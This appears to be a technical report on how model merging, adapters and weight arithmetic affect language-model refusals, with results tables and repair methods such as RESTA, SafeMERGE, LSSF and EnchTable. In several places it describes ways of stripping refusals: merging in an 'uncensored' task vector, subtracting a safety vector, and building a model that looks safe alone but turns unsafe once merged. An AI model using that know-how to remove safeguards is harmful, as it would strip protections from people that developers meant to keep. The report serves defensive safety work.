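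A missing capability module leaves the system safe but less useful. A virologist whose module failed to load would get poor answers and probably complain the same day. Because the failure does little harm and users notice it themselves, putting a dangerous capability in a removable module is the better arrangement whenever a developer can separate that capability cleanly.

How much safety is lost when a safety adapter is removed depends on the core. Zephyr had no explicit safety training, so it had few safeguards without an adapter. The models in the SafeGene experiments had kept some of their refusals, and removing the module would have raised their average ASR from 28.4% to 39.9%. The clinic should therefore choose a core that already refuses harmful requests and use a safety adapter to strengthen those refusals. It can also configure the server to check for the adapter at startup and shut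 down if it is missing.

Developers can also merge the adapter into the core's weights so that nobody can leave it out by accident. This works for a LoRA adapter such as SafeGene, but not for a side network, which has layers of its own. Merging also makes the adapter harder to update or inspect.

Capability modules have the opposite weakness, because they are dangerous when present by mistake. A provider that loads the virology module for the wrong customer gives that customer the capability it meant to restrict, and anyone who obtains the complete weights can switch on every module. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore delete the restricted modules first. Someone trying to teach the model the missing subject would then need suitable data and computing power, whereas they could switch on a module left in the file by changing a 0 to a 1.

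## What model merging does to safety

An operator who finds that an adapter weakens refusals can remove it, but a merged model has no separate part to remove. If the clinic merges its core model with a medical model, only tests can show how much of the core model's refusal behavior remains.

### One misaligned parent

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that a merged model inherits a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. They measured safety by having a classifier judge the merged models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Their remedy was to generate artificial examples of safe behaviour and of the specialist task, and to use both during merging. The resulting models did well on expertise and safety.

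Later experiments have shown that keeping misaligned models out of the merge, as the subtitle suggests, isn't enough, because a parent whose training was entirely harmless can still make the merged model much less safe. Including a small share of a misaligned parent sometimes does little harm. Merging can also make a model safer, as *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) found for medical and finance models, and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found for fine-tuned models merged with their pre-fine-tuning versions.

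### A maths skill and an uncensored model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three cores (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Each merged model combined a core with one of two task vectors, taken either from harmless maths training or from a public "uncensored" version of the same core, altered to remove most of its refusals. They used four merging methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES) and five values of the scaling factor λ.

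Every model received the same 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four methods.

| Core and added skill | Core alone | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 20% | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama, maths | 17% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 30% | 54% |
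| Mistral, maths | 48% | 51% | 65% | 65% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 60% | 64% |

Adding the uncensored model made all three cores less safe, and larger amounts generally reduced safety further. At λ = 0.2, however, ASR rose by only about 15% of the full increase with Qwen and 7% with Llama.

The maths skill did not raise the ASR of Qwen or Llama at any setting. Mistral, however, already complied with 48% of the harmful requests before any merging, and every merge raised that rate. The maths merges were about as harmful as the uncensored ones, and more harmful at some settings. The smallest rises, of 2 to 4 points at λ = 0.2, could be chance with 400 requests. From λ = 0.4 upwards, the rises were 7 to 18 points.

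The last column helps to explain the Mistral result, because at λ = 1 it shows roughly how safe each parent was before merging. Mistral's maths version already complied with about 65% of the requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened its refusals, and merging passed this weakness on to the new model. The clinic could catch a problem like this early by measuring each parent's ASR before merging.

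When Ma, Shi and colleagues used task arithmetic to add the uncensored vector to Qwen with a scaling factor of λ = 0.6, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 46%. The model still solved 80% of the maths problems in GSM8K, the same share as before, so an ordinary quality check would not have caught the loss of safety.

The choice of merging method hardly mattered. For any given core, skill and λ, the four methods gave rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other. This is not very surprising, because each merge contained only one task vector. With one vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same calculation, and there are no opposing changes for TIES to resolve. The methods could still differ when several task vectors are merged at once.

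### Scoring errors and exceptions

Ma, Shi and colleagues say that the apparent safety gain of the maths merges of Qwen and Llama over the original cores is largely a scoring artefact. Most of the gain came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and the answers to those requests passed the official check for word-for-word copying. The maths skill didn't visibly harm either core, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them safer.

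Two classifiers scored each answer, and the team counted it as harmful only if both agreed. To check this rule, they labelled 100 answers themselves, and the rule matched their labels on 84. Some matches happen by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.66, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53 of the 100 answers. One classifier scored higher alone (0.78), while the other scored much lower alone (0.42) because it flagged too many harmless answers. With 16 mismatches in 100 answers, a difference of two or three points between merges means little, but a rise from 20% to 61% is far too large for the mismatches to explain.

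Good refusal training in the core does not guarantee that it will stay safe after a harmless merge. Merging Qwen with a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised its ASR from 20% to 28%. Adding a maths skill to a larger, 14-billion-weight Qwen model raised that model's ASR from 8% to 14%. Both rises exceed the margin of error for 400 requests. The Alpaca result is probably more relevant to the clinic, because the clinic's medical and language models learned from questions and answers in ordinary prose.

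Ma, Shi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights. They measured how much of each task vector lay in the same directions as the change that turns a core into its uncensored version. The figure was about 99% for the uncensored vector, partly by construction, and about 0.1% for the maths vector on all three cores. Yet the maths vector raised Mistral's ASR by up to 18 points. A vector from medical training also scored about 0.1%, so the clinic could not rely on a low figure to clear its medical model.

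Passing these fixed tests also did not predict whether a merged model would withstand deliberate attack.

### Merging five specialists at once

*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (Tung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger merges of five specialists at a time, all fine-tuned from the same starting model. It used seven ordinary merging methods and three sets of models, and compared every merged model with the best specialist in each area.

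| Area | Average loss after merging, in points |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 22.97 |
| Safety | 16.77 |
| Coding | 9.52 |
| Maths | 9.13 |
| Other languages | 2.27 |

The safety score had the second-largest loss, even though one of the five parent models was a safety specialist. This score combines four sets of tests, including one for over-refusal, so it is not the inverse of an attack success rate.

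With five task vectors, safety scores across merging methods ranged from 74.4 to 85.2 for models based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.9 to 73.9 for those based on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 40.4 to 44.6 for those based on Llama 3.2 3B. Task arithmetic was the least safe method for the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B models, but it also had the lowest overall scores there, so part of its low safety score may reflect general damage to the model.

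No merging method was safest for every model. Linear averaging was safest for Gemma, and DARE was safest for the smaller Llama. Fisher merging, a weighted average that gives each model more influence over the weights that most affect its output, was safest for the larger Llama. The clinic would therefore have to try several methods on its own models. A repair step that Tung and colleagues propose recovered 56% of the lost safety on average.

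### Keeping refusals and losing harm grading

Choudhary and colleagues used four methods to merge their two copies of Gemma 3 1B, one that grades medical prompts and one that refuses jailbreaks, and weighted the two equally.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
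| Linear averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

Grading fell below chance under all four merging methods, but most refusals survived. Linear averaging and SLERP produced almost the same model because the two copies' weights pointed in very similar directions. The arc that SLERP follows between them was practically a straight line, and the merging program treats that case as a plain average.

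One might guess that the two kinds of training pushed the weights in opposite directions and cancelled out. The cosine similarity of the two task vectors rules that out as a general explanation. For vectors a and b,

cosine = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it was 0.011, so the two changes hardly opposed each other over the model as a whole.

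The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. If the two vectors in a layer are at right angles and have lengths of 1.1 and 0.27, averaging halves both, so the merged layer moves 0.55 in the refusal direction and only 0.135 in the grading direction. TIES favours the larger vector even more strongly. When the two vectors would have moved the same weight in opposite directions, TIES used the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

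Linear averaging halved the length of both vectors, so size alone can't fully explain the result. Size still matters, probably because the two behaviours compete for the same answer. A model can't both grade a prompt and decline to respond to it, so the stronger tendency determines the response.

Choudhary and colleagues then tested the explanation. The refuser had learned from about 262,000 examples and the grader from about 9,000, which probably accounts for much of the difference in the size of their weight changes. They retrained the refuser on 9,000 examples, which left about one-fortieth as many large changes in its weights, and merged again. If the amount of data had been the whole cause, the merged model should have regained its ability to grade. But its grading accuracy was still only 10.5% under linear averaging and SLERP, and 0.4% under TIES. Only DARE followed by TIES produced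 a model that graded more and refused less. Its accuracy rose to 20.0%, still below guessing, and its refusals fell to 29.2%, about the level of the original Gemma.

They take this as evidence that size is the immediate cause, but caution that the retrained refuser was weaker even before merging. It refused 77.0% of jailbreaks instead of 88.0%, so the rerun changed both the vector's size and the model's tendency to refuse. A cleaner test, which they leave to future work, would scale the two original vectors to the same length before merging them.

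Grading may also be the more fragile behaviour. The original Gemma already refused more than a quarter of the jailbreaks, so the refuser's training strengthened an existing behaviour. But the original Gemma graded almost nothing correctly, so the grader had to learn a new task with its own answer format, and half of that training may be too little to produce a valid grade. Merging the grader with the original Gemma instead of with the refuser would help separate this explanation from the one about size.

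Inspecting the merged model's structure would not have revealed the loss. Gemma has 104 attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier ones, and Choudhary and colleagues identified which of these the grader needed for its task. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of those heads, but the blended weights inside them no longer produced correct grades.

The experiment used one small model and one pair of behaviours, merged only at equal weight, so the percentages may not carry over to the clinic's core. In theory, large changes from long medical training could also outweigh a smaller refusal vector, but the experiment did not test this.

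### Blending a post-trained model with its base

People also merge a post-trained model with its own base model, the version from before post-training. Post-training makes a model overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) show in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that merging can reduce this. They measured overconfidence as calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On a hard knowledge test, the error of Gemma 3 12B was 0.02 before post-training and 0.53 after it. A half-and-half blend reduced the error to about 0.27 and answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the post-trained one.

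A clinic might well want a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, but blending in the base model also dilutes the safety training, so the team ran two safety tests at nine points between the two versions. ToxiGen covers toxic statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

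| Share of the post-trained model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing in just 10% of the base model removed most of the ToxiGen gain from post-training. Gemma kept about a third of the gain and Qwen kept none, so the loss on this test was far out of proportion to the base model's share. Neither test measures refusals, so the attack success rate of these blends could have changed faster, more slowly or hardly at all.

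Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that any blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Their results slightly contradict this. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below their base model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma blends scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above theirs on WMDP. Differences this small may be partly due to chance, and neighbouring blends are too similar to count as separate confirmations.

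There is still good reason to expect more hazardous knowledge in a blend. The paper's main finding is that blends can beat both parents on knowledge tests, and WMDP is one such test. A blend may also follow instructions better than the base model, which could make the same knowledge easier to use.

Even if a blend were never less safe than its base model, that would do little to reassure the clinic, because its patients would be getting the blend in place of the fully post-trained model. The argument is only that a blend adds no new risk to the world, since anyone can already download the base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier themselves say that any blend needs rigorous safety testing before use.

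An operator also can't make up the loss by setting λ above 1 (past 100%) to exaggerate the effect of post-training. Performance collapsed in that range, with the model's score on an instruction-following test falling from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

### How Cohere merged a safety expert into Command A

These losses come from merges in which nobody had trained the parents to fit together. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a case where the company did train them to do so, for a 111-billion-weight model for business customers. Merging was a central part of that model's post-training.

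Cohere first trained a general model to follow instructions. Separate teams then trained six expert models from it, one each for safety, code, maths, languages, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved documents. Cohere merged the six, trained six new experts from the result using reinforcement learning and similar methods, and merged those too. It produced the finished model with a final training stage it calls polishing.

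The safety team trained its expert on requests to refuse and requests to answer, and adjusted the balance between the two. The second kind included harmless requests worded much like dangerous ones. Without these harmless requests, the expert would have learned to refuse too much, and the merged model would have inherited that tendency.

For the merging itself, Cohere used linear averaging with a different share for each expert:

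θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ = 1

Cohere's engineers also tried SLERP and task vectors but found no significant improvement. They tuned each expert's share partly by hand, raising it when the merged model did badly in that expert's area. Because the shares add up to 1, giving the code expert more means giving the others less. They found that raising an expert's share usually helped in its area, but the losses elsewhere were much harder to predict. A developer who raises the code expert's share therefore has to test refusals again.

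Cohere used "leave-one-out" merges to find experts that damaged others. The clinic could do the same with its three models. Suppose it gets these results:

| Models in the merge | ASR |
|---|---|
| Core, medical model and language model | 20% |
| Core and language model | 5% |
| Core and medical model | 18% |

Leaving the medical model out of the merge restores most of the refusals, so the clinic should give that model a smaller share or look for a different one. Testing only the full merge would have shown the problem but not which model caused it.

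When two experts clashed, Cohere changed how it trained them. Every expert's training included a small amount of data from the other areas, which kept the six models compatible. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data could cause clashes. Cohere concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than the best possible performance from each one. This suggests that the coding expert's training should include some refusals, so that its changes are less likely to undo the safety expert's.

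Command A lost little general performance when its experts were merged. Scores fell by an average of 1.8% compared with the experts, and large changes to each expert's share of the merge moved performance in an area by only 2% to 3%. These figures cover many kinds of test and are not specific to safety. The losses were still far smaller than those in the experiments by Tung and colleagues, perhaps because Command A is much larger and its experts were trained to be compatible.

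Polishing the merged model corrected many of its remaining faults. Cohere trained the model on its own best answers, then alternated between two kinds of training on preferences between answers. According to Cohere, this stage had the biggest impact on how safely and helpfully the model responded. Cohere also found that a few steps of gentle fine-tuning after a merge brought many scores back to the experts' level or above it. That fits the earlier finding that models relearn lost refusals quickly.

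After polishing, Command A scored 70.4% on Cohere's test of safe answers to risky prompts, compared with 30.2% for the company's previous model and 80.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time. It refused only 1.1% of the harmless prompts on a public over-refusal test, and customers can make it stricter through the system prompt. These scores show that a developer can use merging and still end up with a reasonably safe model, but they don't show how safe the merged model was before polishing.

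### Merging models from different developers

The clinic can copy only part of this process. It can try several shares, run leave-one-out merges and fine-tune the result on examples of good refusals. It can't add refusals to the training of a medical model that someone else has already finished, and it may not know what data that model learned from. Song and Zheng still call it an open challenge to transfer clinical expertise through merging without compromising safety guardrails.

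As with stacked adapters, testing each part separately isn't enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrated that an attacker can build a model that looks safe alone but becomes unsafe once merged. The clinic should use parent models from developers it has reason to trust, and also test the merged model.

Those tests will be most of the work. Cohere, which tracked about 500 measures for Command A, found that merging was quick and used few resources, but evaluating each candidate used many. The clinic needs far fewer measures. It should also keep the original models and a record of each one's share in the merge, so that it can redo the merge if one of them turns out to be the problem.

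## Restoring safety with weight arithmetic

Operators often discover only after fine-tuning that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. They can rarely repeat the original safety training, because developers seldom publish the data. But a task vector can record how safety training changed a model's weights, just as it can for other training. Several methods store that change and add it back after fine-tuning, which takes little more than one multiplication and one addition per weight.

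### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this kind of repair and called it RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It uses two formulas:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ × δ_safe

Here θ_aligned is a model that refuses harmful requests, θ_unaligned is the same model without its refusals, and θ_tuned is the aligned model after fine-tuning on some task. The number γ sets the strength of the repair.

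The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes the weights usefully but also subtracts λ times the safety vector, δ_safe. Adding back γ × δ_safe leaves a loss of (λ − γ) × δ_safe, so the repair is exact when γ equals λ. Nobody can observe λ directly, so the operator has to choose γ by testing.

In the earlier two-weight example, the safe model was (1.0, 1.4) and the safety vector was (0, +0.4). If the clinic applies the medical training change of (+0.6, −0.2) to the safe model, it gets (1.6, 1.2). Adding half the safety vector gives (1.6, 1.4), which restores the full safety shift. However, the medical training had lowered the second weight to help with medical questions, so the repair also reduces medical skill slightly.

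Bhardwaj and colleagues made a safety vector by fine-tuning an aligned model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracting the fine-tuned model's weights from the original's. This fine-tuning removes refusals and leaves most other abilities alone, so the difference between the two models consists mainly of refusal. The more obvious method, subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the post-trained model's, mixes helpfulness with safety because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. Any vector that restores refusals when added to a model can also weaken them when subtracted.

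They tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned separately on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on maths. They set γ to 0.5 throughout. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the five tasks.

| Test questions | Original model | LoRA fine-tuning | With RESTA | Full fine-tuning | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
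| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

The 100 questions used to make the vector came from CatQA, so HarmfulQA, which covers other topics, is the fairer test. RESTA reduced task performance by about 2.4% on average after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, for example, the coding score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, while the maths score stayed at 26.4%.

The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the original model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of questions. LoRA fine-tuning raised that rate to 53.6%, and RESTA brought it down only to 27.4%. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the safety vector from English examples. The clinic's patients write in Portuguese, so the clinic should test any repair in Portuguese as well as English.

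### Averaging with the aligned parent

A simpler remedy needs no safety vector and no harmful training data. The operator averages the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) × θ_aligned + λ × θ_tuned

This is the same as adding only a fraction λ of the task vector to the aligned model, so the operator dilutes the medical training. Blending a post-trained model with its unaligned base would instead dilute the safety training.

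*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* tested this on three models and four tasks: reasoning, medical assistance, code and tool use. The table gives some of the results. ASR is the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The medical score measures how closely the model's answers resemble reference answers, so it is only a rough guide to their accuracy.

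| Model and task | ASR, aligned | ASR, fine-tuned | ASR, averaged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 0.00% | 30.06% | 0.32% | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 0.00% | 2.25% | 0.71% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 0.58% | 1.41% | 1.15% | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.38% | 2.44% | 1.03% | 65.9% | 67.0% |

Averaging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that Llama 3 had lost in fine-tuning. This matters for the clinic, whose rule against diagnosing patients works only if the core follows it.

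On a second set of harmful requests, the medical Llama's ASR fell from 38.9% to 4.1% with plain averaging, but only to 24.3% with SLERP. The researchers chose each method's λ by task score alone, so the two merged models may contain very different shares of the aligned model, and the gap doesn't prove that SLERP is worse. An operator should also consider ASR and over-refusal when choosing λ.

### SafeMERGE

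RESTA and averaging change every layer, including layers that fine-tuning didn't damage. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) propose repairing only the damaged layers. Their method works on LoRA adapters and needs a second, safe adapter, which they trained on up to 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset.

For each layer, the method first calculates how alignment changed the weights, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. It then compares the task adapter's change, ΔW, with a version of that change projected onto the directions in V:

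C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine(ΔW, C × ΔW)

A high ρ means that the task adapter changed the layer in roughly the directions that alignment had used. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method treats the layer as unsafe and blends in the safe adapter:

ΔW_merged = α × ΔW_task + (1 − α) × ΔW_safe

Djuhera and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on maths problems (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The maths results for two of the models were as follows.

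| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Maths score: fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Both models ended up safer than before fine-tuning, probably because the safe adapter had been through extra safety training.

Choosing the right layers was essential. When the team selected layers by how far their weights had moved, rather than in which direction, Llama's maths score fell to 42.1% and it still gave harmful answers to 17.4% of requests. A layer's weights may move far because the task requires it.

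### LSSF

A safety vector made by breaking a model's refusals can also contain changes unrelated to refusal. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these changes explain why RESTA sometimes damages task performance. Its method, low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF), adds back only part of the vector.

To find that part, they give the aligned model 128 harmful requests together with its refusals, and record each layer's output. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in those outputs. If U is the matrix of those directions, the repair is

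P = UUᵀ

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α × P × δ_safe

Multiplying by P keeps the part of the safety vector that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Layers differ in how widely they spread this information, so the method calculates how many directions to keep for each layer.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to sort news stories, sort questions by topic, and answer medical questions. They mixed harmful examples into the training data, which partly explains the low refusal rates afterward. After training on news stories, Llama refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. LSSF raised this to 100%, while sorting accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA raised refusals only to 51% and cut accuracy to 69%. For Qwen, LSSF raised refusals from 9% to 100% and accuracy from 91% to 92%, and RESTA did almost as well.

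### EnchTable

The clinic may want a medical model that someone else has trained, perhaps directly from a base model that was not trained to refuse. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to transfer safety into such a model from an aligned surrogate model with the same architecture.

They make the safety vector by fine-tuning the surrogate on harmful examples, as in RESTA, but they treat the model's output as a linear function of its weights during training. Earlier work found that vectors made this way interfere less with other tasks.

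They then scale the vector in two ways. An overall factor ties its length to that of the target model's own task vector:

α = β × ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safe‖

With the default β of 0.1, the safety change is one-tenth as long as the task change. Each layer i also gets an interference score s_i, which is higher where the two vectors use overlapping directions. The repaired layer is

θ_i + α × exp(−s_i) × Δ_safe,i

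A layer with no overlap gets the full correction, while a layer with a score of 1 gets about 37% of it.

Wu and colleagues repaired three public models based on Llama 3 8B. These results are for the version that changes only the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

| Model's subject | Harmful answers before | After | Task score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 64.4% |
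| Maths | 47.1% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% |

Changing only the attention layers also reduced harmful answers in two models with other architectures, from 32.4% to 5.4% in a Qwen2.5 coding model and from 64.8% to 15.0% in a Mistral model.

When Wu and colleagues strengthened the correction to the coding model by raising β, harmful answers became rarer until β reached about 0.12, then became more common again. The repair was also weaker against deliberate manipulation. When attackers misrepresented their purpose, the repaired coding and maths models still gave harmful answers 25% to 45% of the time.

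### Comparing the repairs on medical models

The papers on SafeMERGE, LSSF and EnchTable all include a medical model and a comparison with RESTA. Each used its own safety test and task score, so only numbers in the same row of the table are comparable.

| Medical model and measure | Fine-tuned | With RESTA | With the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers (SafeMERGE) | 23.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
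| The same model: questions correct | 78.8% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests not refused (LSSF) | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| The same model: similarity to reference answers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| BioMedical-Llama3-8B: harmful answers (EnchTable) | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% |
| The same model: exam questions correct | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

The EnchTable rows show that applying a repair without testing it is risky. RESTA nearly tripled the medical model's rate of harmful answers and lowered its exam score by 12 points. Averaging with the aligned parent, which Djuhera and colleagues also tried on their own model, gave 14.2% harmful answers and 77.4% correct.

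The researchers who ran each of these comparisons were promoting a new method, and they may not have tuned RESTA as carefully as their own. Tests by other groups have been less encouraging, both for RESTA and for the newer SafeMERGE. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of SafeGene with other methods, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B still had an average ASR of 37.75% after repair with SafeMERGE at its default settings. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applied RESTA to eight public fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and their average safety score rose only from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100.

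The clinic should therefore treat published results as a reason to try a repair, not as a prediction of how well it will work. It also has to run its own tests for over-refusal, because the main results for all five methods leave it out. A repair could double refusals of harmless questions about doses and still score well in every table in this section.

### The case for a separable safety subspace

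SafeMERGE and LSSF both assume that safety occupies a part of weight space that an operator can find and treat separately. A subspace is the set of all changes that can be made by combining a chosen group of directions. In the two-weight example, changes to the second weight alone form a subspace, and the safety vector lies entirely inside it. If real models worked like this, an operator could repair that subspace without changing anything else.

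In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) were early to state the assumption that each task vector contains a region specific to safety, and they trained a mask to find it. They also criticised RESTA because it depends on how well the harmful examples used to build its vector match the safety that a particular model has lost.

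The best evidence that refusal can be separated from the side effects of safety training comes from Zhou and colleagues. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training against jailbreaks, which raised its refusals of AdvBench requests from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the low-rank part of that training's vector to the original Llama, the model again refused 98% of the requests, and its instruction-following score was 81.9%.

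### Testing for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. To build the supposed safety subspace, they compared each aligned model's weights with those of its base model and found the directions in which they had changed most. They repeated this with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

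They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful questions and answers. If Δ is the change from that training and P keeps only the part inside the subspace, they could build two new models:

projected onto the subspace: θ_aligned + PΔ

projected away from it: θ_aligned + (I − P)Δ

If the subspace were specific to safety, projecting onto it would keep the harmful training's effect but little of the maths skill, and projecting away from it would remove the harm and leave the maths skill intact. Ponkshe and colleagues also used random directions as a control.

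The table shows the results of projecting onto half of the possible directions. The maths columns give the share of GSM8K problems solved after maths training. The harm columns give the average harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests after harmful training, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Part of the change kept | Llama 3.2 1B, maths | Llama 3.2 1B, harm | Llama 2 7B, maths | Llama 2 7B, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
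| None (aligned model) | 13% | 2.80 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Random half | 22% | 3.34 | 25% | 2.15 |
| Top half of alignment directions | 25% | 3.51 | 26% | 2.61 |
| All | 36% | 4.07 | 30% | 3.41 |

The alignment directions preserved more of both the harm and the maths skill than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions.

Their figures for Llama 2 are less clear-cut than that conclusion suggests. The alignment directions kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for random directions. For maths, the shares were about 60% and 50%. Safety in Llama 2 therefore seems somewhat concentrated in the alignment directions, though far from cleanly separated. In Llama 3.2, the alignment directions' advantage over random ones was about the same for harm and for maths.

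To test projecting away, the team fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove only the harmful part of the resulting change. This failed because harmfulness and maths skill fell together as the team removed more of the alignment directions. Removing these directions reduced maths skill faster than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

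A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else in the weights, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the changes from different kinds of training directly. For two changes V and W, they found the main directions of each, Q_V and Q_W, and calculated

overlap = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

where k_V and k_W are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if they span the same subspace. For example, if each set has 40 directions, of which they share 10 and the rest are at right angles, the overlap is 10/40 = 0.25. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.01.

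Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions. If safety had its own subspace, both would act there, and they should overlap more with each other than with other kinds of training. Instead, harmful training overlapped most with maths training. In the models fine-tuned only on safe answers, safety training also overlapped most with maths training. The pattern held in every layer and with another method of safety training. The team concludes that safety is entangled with general learning, and that methods based on subspaces can't remove harm without a comparable loss of useful skill.

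### Whether both results can hold

Zhou and colleagues isolated a part of the weights that restored refusals with almost no downside, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no such part. These results may be compatible, because the two teams searched in different ways.

Ponkshe and colleagues searched among the largest changes that alignment made to the weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues found their directions from the activations that harmful requests produce, and got their safety vector from training that did little except break refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that there might be safety directions that nobody could recover from the weight changes alone. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why the search method could matter. In a simplified model of how networks represent concepts, searching the raw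 activations for a safety subspace always leaves some error, but the error can be made as small as one likes if a sparse autoencoder first separates the activations into features.

How a developer trains safety may also determine how separable it is. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured the similarity between the directions that safety training changed and the model's own main directions. The similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning, the method Ponkshe and colleagues used. Safety might therefore be entangled by default but separable if a developer uses a training method that keeps it apart.

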